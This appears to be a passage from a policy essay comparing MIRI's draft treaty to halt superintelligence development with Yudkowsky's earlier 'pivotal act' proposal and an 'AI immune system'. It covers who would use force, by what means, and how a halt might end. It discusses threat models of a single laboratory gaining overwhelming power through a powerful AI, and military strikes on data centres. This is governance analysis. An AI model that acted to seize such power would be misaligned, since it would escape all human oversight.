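In 2021 Yudkowsky saw no solution without AGI. He called for an international moratorium in 2023, and in 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues cite the book at the start of their announcement, and the draft sets out what the halt the book calls for might look like in practice. MIRI seems to have decided to ask for what it thinks would work, whether or not governments are ready to accept it.

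The reasoning behind a pivotal act and a treaty is largely the same, but Yudkowsky has changed his mind about who should stop unsafe developers and how. A pivotal act requires a laboratory to align an extremely powerful AI on the first real attempt, while a treaty requires inspectors. The draft treaty also tries to halt progress in both hardware and software, which *AGI Ruin* set as the condition for lifting the deadline.

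Christiano made a similar case in 2022. He agreed that a strict policy on AI would be an unusual political success, but thought the chance of achieving it was much higher than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gave humanity. He argued that someone that pessimistic about alignment would need to be extremely confident that such a policy would fail to prefer a plan in which a laboratory gains overwhelming power. MIRI's current strategy fits this argument well, though the institute may have adopted it for other reasons.

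A treaty also needs force, but would use it differently.

| | Burning all GPUs | AI immune system | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One developer | Many states and companies | The United States and China, though any member may act on credible evidence |
| Who is subject to force | Everyone who owns a GPU | Owners of equipment that seems to run a rogue AI | Members who break the rules, and outsiders who work towards superintelligence |
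| Means | Nanomachines | Electromagnetic pulses | Inspections and sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes |
| Warning | None | Unspecified | Published rules, and normally other pressure before an attack |
| Needs a very powerful AI | Yes | Possibly, to detect rogue AIs | No |

The treaty would allow force, including against countries that never signed. A member could attack a foreign data centre if it had credible evidence that the owner was working towards superintelligence or about to start. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it if it resumed such work. The coalition's council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against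 itself.

Even so, the treaty is much less coercive than a pivotal act. Most owners would keep their chips and go on using existing AI. Governments could change or end the rules, which they could not do with nanomachines under someone else's control. Anyone who feared an attack would know how to avoid one, which should reduce the panic that Critch expects a laboratory's secret plan to cause. The treaty is weakest against a determined nuclear power that has not joined it. Bombing that country's data centres could start a nuclear war, but leaving them alone could defeat the treaty's purpose.

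It is also unclear how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a record of success lasting years and the world has a single, internationally monitored project. In a discussion of *An International Agreement* on the forum LessWrong, one participant answered the complaint that the treaty has no exit plan by saying that its governing body could decide how to change the rules. That leaves the plan to be chosen later, which may be all that anyone can offer now, but a country that gives up a lead in AI will want to know what conditions would end the halt.

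As of December 2026 the treaty is only a proposal. In a memo updated in October, MIRI collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures, and says China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance. But being willing to talk is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres, and in November the US government was still tightening restrictions on China's access to chips.

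Barnett thinks states' refusal to accept inspections is reversible, because governments can change their minds. He considers algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Governments that aren't ready for a ban could keep the option open by tracking chips and preparing ways to verify how the chips are used, and he thinks doing so today would cost relatively little.
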